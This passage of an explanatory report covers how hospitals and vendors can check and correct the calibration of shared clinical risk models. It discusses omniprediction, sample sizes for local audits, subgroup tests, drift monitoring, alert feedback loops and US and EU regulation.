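A hospital that planned its staffing from this model's predictions would prepare for 250 cases that never came, and it would misjudge its costs. Casacuberta and colleagues show that a stronger property, loss outcome indistinguishability, does require a form of both calibration and multiaccuracy, under mild conditions on the losses. Under this property, the difference in cost between acting on the model and following a rival rule is about the same for simulated and real outcomes. A hospital could therefore estimate how much replacing its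 current alert rule would reduce its costs before it had collected any outcomes. A vendor should promise not just omniprediction but also calibration and multiaccuracy, which hospitals can check and use.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The example also shows that the guarantee means little when the comparison class contains only weak rules. An omnipredictor that does as well as every single-finding rule may still be useless. Before relying on the guarantee, a hospital should check whether the comparison class includes the rules it would otherwise use, such as its current early warning score or a model trained on its own records. A local model that uses inputs missing from the vendor's data is outside any class the vendor could have tested.

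*Omnipredictors* proves that a predictor multicalibrated for a collection of functions is an omnipredictor for those functions, and for sparse linear combinations of them, if the losses are convex and do not change too abruptly. The guarantee can fail for rules that apply a cutoff to the same functions, as an alert does. Step calibration extends the guarantee to these rules by checking every cutoff on every rival score.

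The definitions also assume that a hospital's total cost is the sum of separate costs for each patient, which is not true when staff can answer only so many alerts or become less responsive as alerts increase. They further assume that each patient's cost depends only on the action and the outcome, but two patients with the same risk of a clot may have very different risks of bleeding from the treatment. A panpredictor can allow for this if the record identifies who is at risk of bleeding, because the hospital can then set a separate threshold for that group.

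Finally, the guarantee applies to the population that supplied the data, with outcomes as recorded there. Online algorithms relax the population condition by updating the predictions as outcomes arrive. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) cites algorithms whose total excess loss over T patients grows roughly as √(T × log(number of rules × number of losses)). With 1,000 rules and 100 losses, and ignoring constants, this is about 0.034 per patient after 10,000 patients and 0.0034 after a million. Never alerting has a loss of 0.03 in the sepsis example, so only the second figure would be useful there.

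### A hospital that was not in the data

A hospital that installs a finished model usually had no part in training it. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) study a version of this problem, using outcomes from one population to estimate the average outcome in another. The standard method, propensity score weighting, gives more weight to people in the first population who resemble the second, so it needs new weights for each new population. Kim and colleagues instead learn one multicalibrated predictor from the first population and average its predictions over any other. They call a predictor that works this way universally adaptable, and they found that its estimates were competitive with those from propensity score weighting.

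A change in the mix of patients is equivalent to reweighting the original ones. Suppose 20% of a vendor's patients are frail and have a 10% risk, while the other 80% have a 2% risk. A model that predicts the overall rate of 3.6% for everyone is calibrated on these patients. At a new hospital where half the patients are frail, the event rate is 6%, so this model's prediction is 2.4 percentage points too low. A model with the correct average in both groups would predict 6% on average. Counting each frail patient in the original data 2.5 times and each other patient 0.625 times gives the new hospital's mix. A predictor that is multiaccurate for that weighting function has the right average at the new hospital.

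The same argument extends to alerts if the developer checks the weighted version of every step test. The vendor does not need to know the new hospital's patient mix, as long as the collection of functions contains that hospital's weights. But errors grow with the weights, so a tolerance of one percentage point could become 2.5 points among frail patients. Weighting also cannot make up for missing data if the new hospital treats a kind of patient the vendor has never seen.

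The argument also requires patients with the same record to have the same risk in both places. A multicalibrated model can therefore adapt to a hospital with older or sicker patients, but not to one that treats patients differently, records family history more selectively or misses diagnoses. Kapash and colleagues found that their corrections still helped after the population changed, which suggests that the method can be useful in medicine, but they did not test decisions at different cost ratios.

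### How much clinical evidence there is

The case for omniprediction in hospitals is still almost entirely mathematical. Balakrishnan and colleagues motivate panprediction with medical decisions, but like Noarov and Roth, they prove theorems and do not test their methods on patients. In experiments on simulated data and sales forecasts, Gibbs and Tibshirani found that methods targeting omniprediction directly did better than those targeting multicalibration or calibrated multiaccuracy.

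Ordinary training may already provide part of the benefit. A logistic regression fitted in the standard way is multiaccurate for each of its own inputs on its training data, because the fitting equations set the average of input × (y − p) to zero. Isotonic regression then gives the best non-decreasing adjustment of its predictions for every cost ratio. This combination is not guaranteed to do as well as rules that apply a cutoff to an input, but a flexible model trained on many patients may come close to that guarantee. Hansen and colleagues found that multicalibration rarely helped models that were already well calibrated, which is a reason to expect modest gains from it.

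Existing data would allow a direct test. Researchers could train one omnipredictor on records from many intensive care units, and train a separate model for each unit at each of several cost ratios. They could then compare the models' net benefit on later patients, both at those units and at units left out of the training data. The comparison would also need to include an ordinary model with isotonic recalibration, since that is what a hospital would otherwise use.

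## Auditing a model after it is installed

Before a hospital can correct a shared model, it has to know how far the predicted risks are from what happens to its own patients. An audit needs each patient's predicted risk, the alerts that fired, what staff did in response and whether the event occurred. From these records, the hospital should produce:

- a smoothed calibration plot with confidence intervals
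- the event rate among patients whose predicted risk is close to the alert threshold
- the net benefit of the alerts at that threshold, compared with acting on everyone and on no one
- the same results for each patient group that is large enough

The event rate near the threshold needs its own calculation. When the event is rare, most patients have low predicted risks, so a calibration plot can look good overall but still be very uncertain at the threshold.

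### Which measures to report

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) is guidance that Van Calster and colleagues wrote for the STRATOS initiative, an international group that advises medical researchers on statistics. They assessed 32 measures and recommend that every report include the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the event.

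They looked for two properties. A measure should be proper, in the same sense as the losses described earlier. It should also either ignore the harms of errors, as the AUROC does, or weigh them correctly, as net benefit does. Seventeen measures had both properties, 14 had one, and F1 had neither.

The ovarian tumour model ADNEX is an example of what can go wrong with an improper measure. It underestimated risk in 894 women, so researchers recalibrated it on the same women and compared the results at a 10% threshold.

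| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between predicted and observed risk | 9.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 women | 443 | 444 |
| Share of women classified correctly | 79% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The recalibrated model flagged 13 more cancers and 105 more benign tumours, or about eight unnecessary operations for each extra cancer. At a 10% threshold, up to nine are acceptable, so the change was barely worthwhile. The share of tumours classified correctly fell because that measure counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. A hospital that judged the recalibration by that share or by F1 would have rejected it.

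The group also advises against the area under the precision-recall curve, which many researchers prefer to the AUROC for rare events. The precision-recall measure ignores true negatives, and its value depends on prevalence. The group calls the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a traditional check of calibration, outdated. The test can miss serious miscalibration in a small sample and flag a trivial error in a very large one, and it doesn't show the direction or size of the problem.

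Their advice to report confidence intervals for most measures but not for net benefit is more debatable. They argue that a hospital should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain the estimate is. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) describes the same rule. The rule is sound for a hospital that must decide today, but one that could wait and collect more data also needs to know how likely its choice is to be wrong.

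### How many patients an audit needs

To estimate an event rate r to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

1.96² × r × (1 − r) / m²

patients. For a rate of 20% and a margin of five percentage points, this is 246. All of them must have a predicted risk near 20%, and if 2% of admissions do, the hospital needs 12,300 admissions.

A margin of five points may be good enough for Hospital B, which has a threshold of 20%. If the actual rate is five points off, a wrong decision does at most as much harm as 0.25 false alarms per patient, or five false alarms if there are 20 such patients per 1,000 admissions. Hospital A needs a narrower margin because, at its 5% threshold, a five-point margin would run from zero to 10%. Estimating a 5% rate to within two points requires 456 patients in the band.

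Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show that the earlier rule of thumb, 200 patients with the event and 200 without it, can be too few. They simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients, of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients. About 43 patients in each study deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated event rate ranged from zero to about 30%.

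Riley and colleagues calculated that a study of this model would need 949 patients, 408 of them with the event, to estimate the calibration slope with a confidence interval 0.3 wide. Even with that many patients, the simulated calibration curves differed by 5 to 15 points over most of the range. More than doubling the sample to 2,137 patients narrowed this only to 5 to 10 points. The required sample size depends on the event rate and the spread of predicted risks, so each hospital has to repeat the calculation. Riley and colleagues provide software for this. A hospital with a fixed set of records can instead use its sample size to calculate how precise its audit will be.

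Small hospitals cannot reach these numbers quickly. The two critical access hospitals at Mass General Brigham together have about 2,000 encounters a month, so they would need six months to collect 12,300. They would probably need much longer in practice, because sepsis is rare there and the share of patients with a predicted risk near 20% is probably well below 2%. If it were 0.5%, they would need 49,200 encounters, or two years of combined records. As a cruder check, they could use the 102 sepsis cases they saw in five and a half months to estimate the ratio of observed to predicted cases to within about 20%. This would detect predicted risks that are double the true risk on average, but it would miss overestimates for some patients that are offset by underestimates for others.

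Riley and colleagues suggest combining records from several hospitals to increase the sample. The pooled result describes the average hospital, and opposite errors at different hospitals can cancel out. Pooling therefore works best among hospitals of the same type that define the event in the same way. Even then, each hospital should give some weight to its own results, as in the shrinkage method for recalibration.

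### Searching for groups that nobody listed

A hospital can check calibration by age, sex or ward, but the patients with the wrong risks may belong to a group that nobody thought to check. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, devised a test for whether any such group exists:

1. Use part of the audit data to train several models that predict the audited model's errors from the patients' records.
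2. Sort the remaining patients by the size of their predicted error, largest first.
3. Go down the list, adding up each patient's actual error (the outcome minus the predicted risk), weighted by the predicted error.
4. Compare the highest total with the totals that arise by chance when the model's risks are correct to within a chosen tolerance.

The earlier example of 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 10% shows why sorting helps. The errors of all 1,000 patients add up to zero. If the trained models put the 100 dialysis patients first, the unweighted total reaches 18 after them, because the risk model predicted 10 events and 28 occurred. By chance, the total at that point would typically vary by about 3. The next 900 patients bring it back to zero.

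Feng and colleagues tried the test on a model of one-year mortality at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital. They trained the model on 250,000 patients and audited it on samples of 4,000 to 8,000, with a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points. Their test's detection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the older tests they compared it with. Plots suggested that the model underestimated risk for patients under 60 with a predicted risk above 40%. The test guarantees only that some group is miscalibrated, so the hospital should confirm any group found in the plots on new patients before correcting that group's predicted risks.

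Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, use a similar running total to give a model a single score. Within each group, they sort patients by predicted risk and find the range of risks with the largest total error. They divide that error by the amount expected by chance, then report the worst group. Without that division, the score was mostly noise from small groups. Their software can also create the groups by repeatedly picking a variable at random and keeping the patients on one side of its median. The score is useful for comparing versions of a model, but it does not reflect any hospital's threshold.

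### Pockets of similar patients

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for errors among patients who are alike in ways that matter for the outcome. They train a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict the outcome from the records. Two patients count as similar if many trees sort them into the same final branch, and an algorithm uses this similarity to divide the patients into "pockets". A simpler method creates a second set of pockets, which is better at catching errors that follow one strong predictor. They then compare predicted and observed outcomes in each pocket, using patients not used to form it.

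In simulations, they planted an error in a known set of patients and measured how well each method found it. When the error affected one demographic group, their method beat the best alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. When it affected everyone in a region of the data, their method did so in 12 of 15 scenarios at the smaller of two error sizes. It did worse when the error followed a variable unrelated to the outcome, because the trees are not built to separate patients by such a variable. In those cases, a method that learned from the model's errors, as Feng and colleagues' test does, was better. A hospital with the resources should therefore use both approaches.

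The researchers also audited APACHE IVa, which predicts whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital, on 20,923 stays at 40 hospitals.

| Patients | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| Low risk, mostly without a blood gas test | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| Mostly on ventilators | 21.2% | 16.9% |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% |

Half of the patients were in the low-risk pocket, where predicted mortality was more than twice the observed rate. A single downward shift that corrected the overall average would lower the moderate-risk predictions to about 4%, below the observed 5.4%. The evidence is strongest for the low-risk pocket. The error among ventilated patients was no longer significant under a stricter standard, which the researchers' simulations suggest is necessary when patients are clustered by hospital. They also added this analysis after using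 the same patients for another one.

Their other example uses synthetic records based on the data of Obermeyer and colleagues, who studied the program that used medical costs as a measure of need. After the researchers converted its score to a number of chronic conditions, the average prediction was 1.35 and the actual average was 1.36. But the score was 0.78 conditions too low in a pocket of patients with high blood pressure and several other illnesses, and too high in the four healthier pockets. The underestimated pocket contained 49% of the records for Black patients and 33% of those for white patients. Within it, the score underestimated illness by 0.61 more conditions for Black patients than for white patients. Raising every score in the pocket by the same amount would reduce the unfairness caused by Black patients being more likely to be in it, but would leave the gap between Black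 and white patients within it.

When the data come from many hospitals, the method tests a pocket only if it includes patients from at least 15 of them and no hospital supplies more than 20% of the pocket's patients. The APACHE audit did not test the pocket of neurological patients because one hospital supplied too large a share of them. The method therefore suits a vendor or a network of hospitals better than a single site.

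### False discoveries

Testing a model's calibration in many patient groups can produce false findings of error. If a hospital tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level and the model is perfectly calibrated in all of them, the chance of at least one false finding is 64% when the tests are independent. Testing each group at 0.25% brings this back to about 5%, but it also widens the confidence intervals, so estimating a 20% event rate to within five points would take about 585 patients per group instead of 246.

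Modenesi and colleagues widen their intervals just enough to limit the chance of any false finding across all the pockets, and allow for correlation between patients at the same hospital. In most simulations without any planted error, about 5% of runs or fewer produced a false finding. The figure was 9.1% when patients came from 150 unequal clusters, which resembles a network of hospitals, so a vendor would need a stricter setting.

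Finding no error can also mislead, because a small group may have too few patients to reveal even a large one. The hospital should report how large an error its data can rule out. In the low-risk pocket of the intensive care data, for example, Modenesi and colleagues could rule out an average error above 1.1 percentage points for a newer model they had trained. They could draw no conclusion about the neurological patients.

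### When alerts change the outcome

Once staff respond to alerts, the audit no longer measures the risk the model was built to predict. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 30% risk of readmission for each of 1,000 patients at Hospital B. Staff respond to the alerts by arranging follow-up care, which halves the risk. The audit then finds 150 readmissions where the model predicted 300, so the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two.

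If the hospital recalibrates its 30% predictions to 15%, they fall below its 20% threshold and the alerts stop. Without the follow-up that the alerts prompted, the risk returns to 30%, and 150 more patients in every 1,000 are readmitted. The next audit finds twice as many readmissions as predicted, and recalibrating again restarts the alerts. The original predictions were right, because a hospital deciding whether to arrange follow-up needs to know the risk without it.

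Other measures of performance can be just as misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy only to the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts short survival for fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond best to radiotherapy. Suppose the centre used to treat everyone, half the patients had fast-growing tumours, and six-month survival was 30% for them and 50% for the rest. If survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 20% when they no longer get treatment, the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.66, because the model's use has harmed the patients it ranked lowest and so made its ranking more accurate.

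A calibration plot would show that patients with a predicted survival of 30% now survive only 20% of the time. But an analyst might conclude that the model was too optimistic and lower the prediction, which would strengthen the case for withholding treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has not improved anyone's outcome. If the same predicted risks are right both times, the actual risks have not changed. Either staff treated patients as before, or the changes in treatment had no effect. The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no predictor and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. In a model with many predictors, benefits to some patients could cancel out harms to others with the same score.

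The result also applies only if treatment can change the event the model predicts. An alert for sepsis that is already developing may save lives by prompting earlier antibiotics, without changing who has sepsis, so the model could stay calibrated and still be useful. But if a readmission model were still perfectly calibrated after a year of alerts, that would be a reason to ask whether the follow-up prevents readmissions.

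### Estimating the risk without alerts

The simplest remedy is a silent trial, like the one at Mass General Brigham, in which staff do not see the scores. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials because they test a model under real conditions without affecting care. But the results of a silent trial describe the hospital only as it was before the alerts began. Practice varies, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed models, cites a 2026 study that found no formal guidance on silent trials in health care.

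After the alerts begin, a hospital can withhold a random share of them and use those patients to estimate the untreated risk. If it withholds 10% of alerts, it needs 2,460 patients just above the threshold to get 246 without an alert. If follow-up would have halved a 20% risk, about 25 of the 246 would have an avoidable readmission. Withholding alerts at random is easier to justify when clinicians do not know whether follow-up helps.

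*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to detect a decline in a model's performance when clinicians act on its predictions. In the simulations, the risk of readmission suddenly rose by 10 or 20 percentage points, either for everyone or for a subgroup. Monitoring that ignored the effect of treatment sometimes detected the change first and sometimes almost last. Randomising treatment sped up detection only when the change affected patients under the option that clinicians used less often.

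The most sensitive method checked whether predictions were too extreme in any subgroup, accounting for the treatment each patient received. It worked about as well when treatment was not randomised. But it assumes the records contain every factor that influences both treatment and outcome, which a hospital cannot verify.

That method needs a model that predicts each patient's risk under each treatment option. In the readmission example, the model would predict 30% without follow-up and 15% with it. The hospital would find that the 15% matched the outcomes of patients who had follow-up, and would keep using the 30% to trigger alerts. Developing such a model requires either large randomised trials or detailed records of why clinicians treated some patients and not others. If staff follow every alert, the records will include no untreated high-risk patients.

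Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial to find out whether the alerts help patients. The trial gives some randomly chosen clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. It measures the alerts' effect even if nobody knows the untreated risks, but *AI as an intervention* notes that trials are costly, so few hospitals could repeat one after every update.

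### Drift over time

Calibration also changes over time at a single hospital, for many of the same reasons it differs between hospitals. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that a hospital should therefore report how long each period of miscalibration lasted and how severe it was, instead of one calibration plot. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found that even a cardiovascular model that allows for treatment overestimated risk slightly more the later it was applied, consistent with a long-term fall in cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom.

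A common way to detect drift is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. After each patient, the hospital adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions from every possible starting date to the present, and plots the largest total. This total stays small while the model is calibrated and grows steadily once calibration is lost. An alarm sounds when it crosses a limit. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) develops a CUSUM chart that also estimates when calibration was lost. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to models that influence treatment, and uses it to look for drift during the COVID-19 pandemic in a model that predicts nausea after surgery.

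The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes methods that try to detect drift without waiting for outcomes, for example from changes in the average predicted risk. These methods can give early warning that the patients have changed, but they would miss a new treatment that lowers the risk of patients whose records look the same as before.

A hospital can also repeat an ordinary calibration test at regular intervals. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes one that needs only four running totals for each risk group, so the hospital does not have to reread old records. In a simulation, it detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. Totals that run from the day of installation can hide a recent change, so the hospital should restart them every month or quarter. Repeated testing also creates false alarms. Ten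 tests at the 5% level produced a false alarm in 21% of runs, and testing at the 0.5% level reduced this to 3%.

Drift can go unnoticed for a long time when events are rare. Suppose the actual risk of sepsis falls by a fifth while the predictions stay the same. At a hospital where the model expects sepsis in 3.3% of stays, a single test at the 5% level needs about 5,700 stays to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At a rate of 0.9%, it needs about 21,500, which is nearly two years of encounters at one of the critical access hospitals if the two are equally busy. A vendor that combined data from 60 such hospitals could take less than two weeks to detect a change they all shared, but could still miss a change at only one hospital.

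## Who is responsible for checking calibration

No general federal rule in the United States requires anyone to check whether a shared risk model is calibrated at a particular hospital. The vendor and the hospital can each do part of the checking, but neither has all the information needed.

### What the vendor and the hospital can see

The vendor has the model, the training data and many customers whose results it could compare. It usually doesn't know which patients at a given hospital went on to have the event, or how that hospital weighs a missed case against a false alarm. The hospital has its patients' outcomes and charts, and its own view of how serious each error is. But it may not know how a proprietary model uses each input, and it can't tell from its own results whether other hospitals have the same calibration problem.

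Suppose a model predicts 60 sepsis cases at a hospital over six months and only 40 occur. Chance would typically move the count by about 8, so the model probably overestimates risk there. If most other hospitals using the model see a similar shortfall, the likely cause is something they share, such as a faulty software update, and the vendor can correct it once for everyone. If no other hospital does, the cause is probably local. It might be a wrongly connected data field, which the hospital and the vendor would have to trace together, or missing diagnosis codes, which someone would have to find by reading charts.

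Each hospital should set its own alert threshold, because the vendor doesn't know how that hospital weighs errors. But the vendor has to warn hospitals before it changes the scores, so that they can convert their thresholds.

### How many hospitals test their models

In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models built into their electronic health records, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota led the analysis, published in *Health Affairs* in 2025. Among hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely both to have models and to evaluate them, the University of Minnesota School of Public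 Health reports. Hospitals that used a shared model from their record vendor were less likely to test it locally than hospitals that built their own, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that oversees health record software, analysed the same survey and the next year's in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). The report separates hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some. In 2023, 63% had tested all or most for accuracy and 44% for bias, which is close to Nong's figures. Another 17% had tested at least a few for accuracy, and another 29% at least a few for bias, so many of the hospitals that Nong's figures leave out probably did some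 testing. By 2024, the share that tested all or most had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias.

The table shows the share of hospitals in 2024 that did each kind of check on all or most of their models.

| Hospitals | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a health system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
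| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other record vendors | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Accuracy testing varied more with health system membership than with hospital size. Among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, 65% tested for accuracy, compared with 74% of those with more than 400 beds. That 9-point gap is much smaller than the 35-point gap between independent hospitals and members of a system. A small hospital in a system can use the system's analysts. But the survey counted tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so some small hospitals may have answered yes because of a test on pooled records, which can hide the model's errors at their own site.

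In 2024, 82% of hospitals said they had tested at least some models for accuracy and 15% didn't know, which leaves about 3% that reported no testing. The respondent was usually the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Yet 74% of hospitals said more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, and 38% named at least four. A hospital can therefore have several groups responsible for evaluation and an information chief who doesn't know whether any of them has tested the models.

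We can learn little about calibration from these figures. The survey's example of an accuracy check was sensitivity or specificity, and its example of a bias check was equal false positive rates across patient groups. A hospital could do both checks without comparing predicted risks with event rates. The bias check could lead a hospital to reject a well-calibrated model, because such models usually have unequal error rates across groups.

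### US certification rules

Since January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 has required vendors of federally certified record software to publish information about the predictive tools they supply. The rule lists 31 "source attributes", including the tool's intended population, its training data, and how the vendor validated it and will monitor it. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) explains that a vendor must provide this information only for tools it supplies.

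HTI-1 required vendors to report on a tool's validity but let them choose the measure, so they could report an AUROC and leave out the calibration plot. One of the attributes to report was the tool's validity in local data, but the software could indicate that no result was available.

ONC has now withdrawn these requirements. Its new rule, HTI-5, takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it kept the proposed change to the requirements for AI tools. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that vendors will no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date or follow the earlier rule's risk management practices.

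Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for the change. Clinicians rarely opened the labels, compliance costs discouraged investment, and ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The commentary replies that the labels were mainly for the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety, as some public commenters had also argued.

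Losing the labels affects calibration mostly indirectly. A hospital could seldom learn from them whether 10% of patients given a 10% risk had the event, but they could help it work out why a model was miscalibrated, because they described the patients and the event definition that the vendor had used. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the same 31 attributes in their purchase contracts, and again with every model update. A hospital could also ask for the predicted probabilities, a calibration plot from hospitals like its own, and notice before the vendor changes the scores. A large health system is more likely to get such terms than an independent hospital.

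### Other rules and guidance

The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals and clinicians that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools cause discrimination. It does not require calibration or a local test. Because the duty to search covers only tools that use such traits, a hospital that meets it could still overlook a model that leaves out race but is badly calibrated for Black patients.

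The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software, partly on the condition that clinicians can check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying on it. In its 2022 guidance, the agency listed software that detects sepsis and sends an alert as an example of a device. It relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026, mainly for tools that offer a single recommendation. According to Nonalgorithmic, many tools inside record systems fall outside device review.

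For software that does need review, the manufacturer has to show that it works, but no general rule requires evidence of calibration or a test at each hospital. The FDA also lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes each future change, how the manufacturer will test it and what result would be good enough. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The changes can differ from one site to another, so a vendor could get advance approval to recalibrate a model at each hospital. The plan could make calibration at each site an explicit condition, but vendors choose whether to write one.

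The European Union's AI Act gives duties to both vendors and hospitals when a system is high-risk, a category that includes emergency triage systems and much medical device software. Vendors must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state how they measured it, use data that reflect the setting in which the system will run, and monitor the system after sale. Hospitals must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system's performance and report serious problems. The Act has no specific rule on calibration and does not require a statistical test at each hospital, though the duty to consider the setting comes close to requiring one. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

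The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, to assess its risks and biases, and to keep monitoring its quality. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital doesn't need a calibration check to keep its accreditation.

### Should every hospital test?

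In 2023, Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that recurring local validation should replace the usual practice of testing a model at a few outside hospitals. A model that works well at some hospitals may not work well at the next, so each hospital should test it before switching it on and at regular intervals afterwards. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) makes a similar case, and Wong and colleagues, who tested Epic's second sepsis model, recommend local validation too.

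Swaminathan and colleagues object that separate studies at about 5,000 US hospitals with intensive care units would be impractical, and that new hospitals can use a known cause of miscalibration as a guide without collecting more data. They also consider regional testing inadequate, because patients in different parts of New York City often differ more from one another than patients in New York State differ from patients in Nebraska.

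Nigam Shah, a Stanford researcher, co-authored both papers, so the two camps overlap. Repeating a test costs much less once software records scores and outcomes in the same form everywhere, which weakens the cost objection. Wong and colleagues finished their analysis of 227,091 encounters in four weeks, but they had research staff and had already collected the data.

Cheap tests would still give some hospitals wrong results. If 5,000 hospitals each tested a perfectly calibrated model every quarter at the usual 5% significance level, about 250 would get a false warning each time. The smallest hospitals would also miss many real calibration errors.

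Causal knowledge also has limits. Researchers discovered that clinics and trials record family history of prostate cancer differently only because they had tested models in several places. A clinic can use that discovery only if it knows how its own doctors record family history. No general theory would have revealed that hospitals counted emergency visits differently, which made the readmission model less accurate at the safety-net hospital.

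It is therefore better for every hospital to check its own data and definitions, and for small hospitals to share the statistical testing. Even a hospital with ten beds can check its data and definitions, because this doesn't require hundreds of cases. Before switching a model on, it can confirm that each input comes from the right field and that its definition of the event matches the vendor's. It can also review a sample of charts for missed diagnoses.

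### Sharing the work

Small hospitals can pool their results without sharing patient records. Wong and colleagues analyzed each health system's data on site and combined only the results. For a calibration check, each hospital would need to share three totals for each band of predicted risk: the number of patients, the sum of their predicted risks and the number of events.

Suppose each of four hospitals has 250 patients with a predicted risk of about 5%. The model predicts 12.5 events at each hospital, and 8 occur. A shortfall that large could easily be chance at any one hospital. But together the hospitals have 32 events where the model predicted 50, and a difference of that size would occur by chance only about once in 100 times. They would have good reason to think that the model overestimates risk for such patients, although calibration at some of the four might still differ from the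 average.

Hospitals should choose partners that resemble them in the ways that affect calibration. Critical access hospitals in different states may have more in common with each other than with the academic centre in the nearest city. Grouping hospitals by how they treat and record patients, rather than by location, partly answers the objection about regions. Each hospital can then use shrinkage to combine the group's correction with its own.

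A vendor could run these tests for all its customers. Its software already calculates the scores and often stores the outcomes, so the vendor could send every hospital a quarterly calibration plot that includes the average for similar hospitals. This would help independent hospitals most, since they are the least likely to test models themselves. It would also let the vendor see which errors its customers share.

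If the vendor checks calibration, it is judging its own product. Hospitals should therefore agree on the performance measures and the definition of the event before the vendor sees any results. The definition of the event was central to the dispute over Epic's first sepsis model. Hospitals should also be free to publish the results they receive. An outside group, such as a university or a state hospital association, could rerun the analysis at a random sample of sites.
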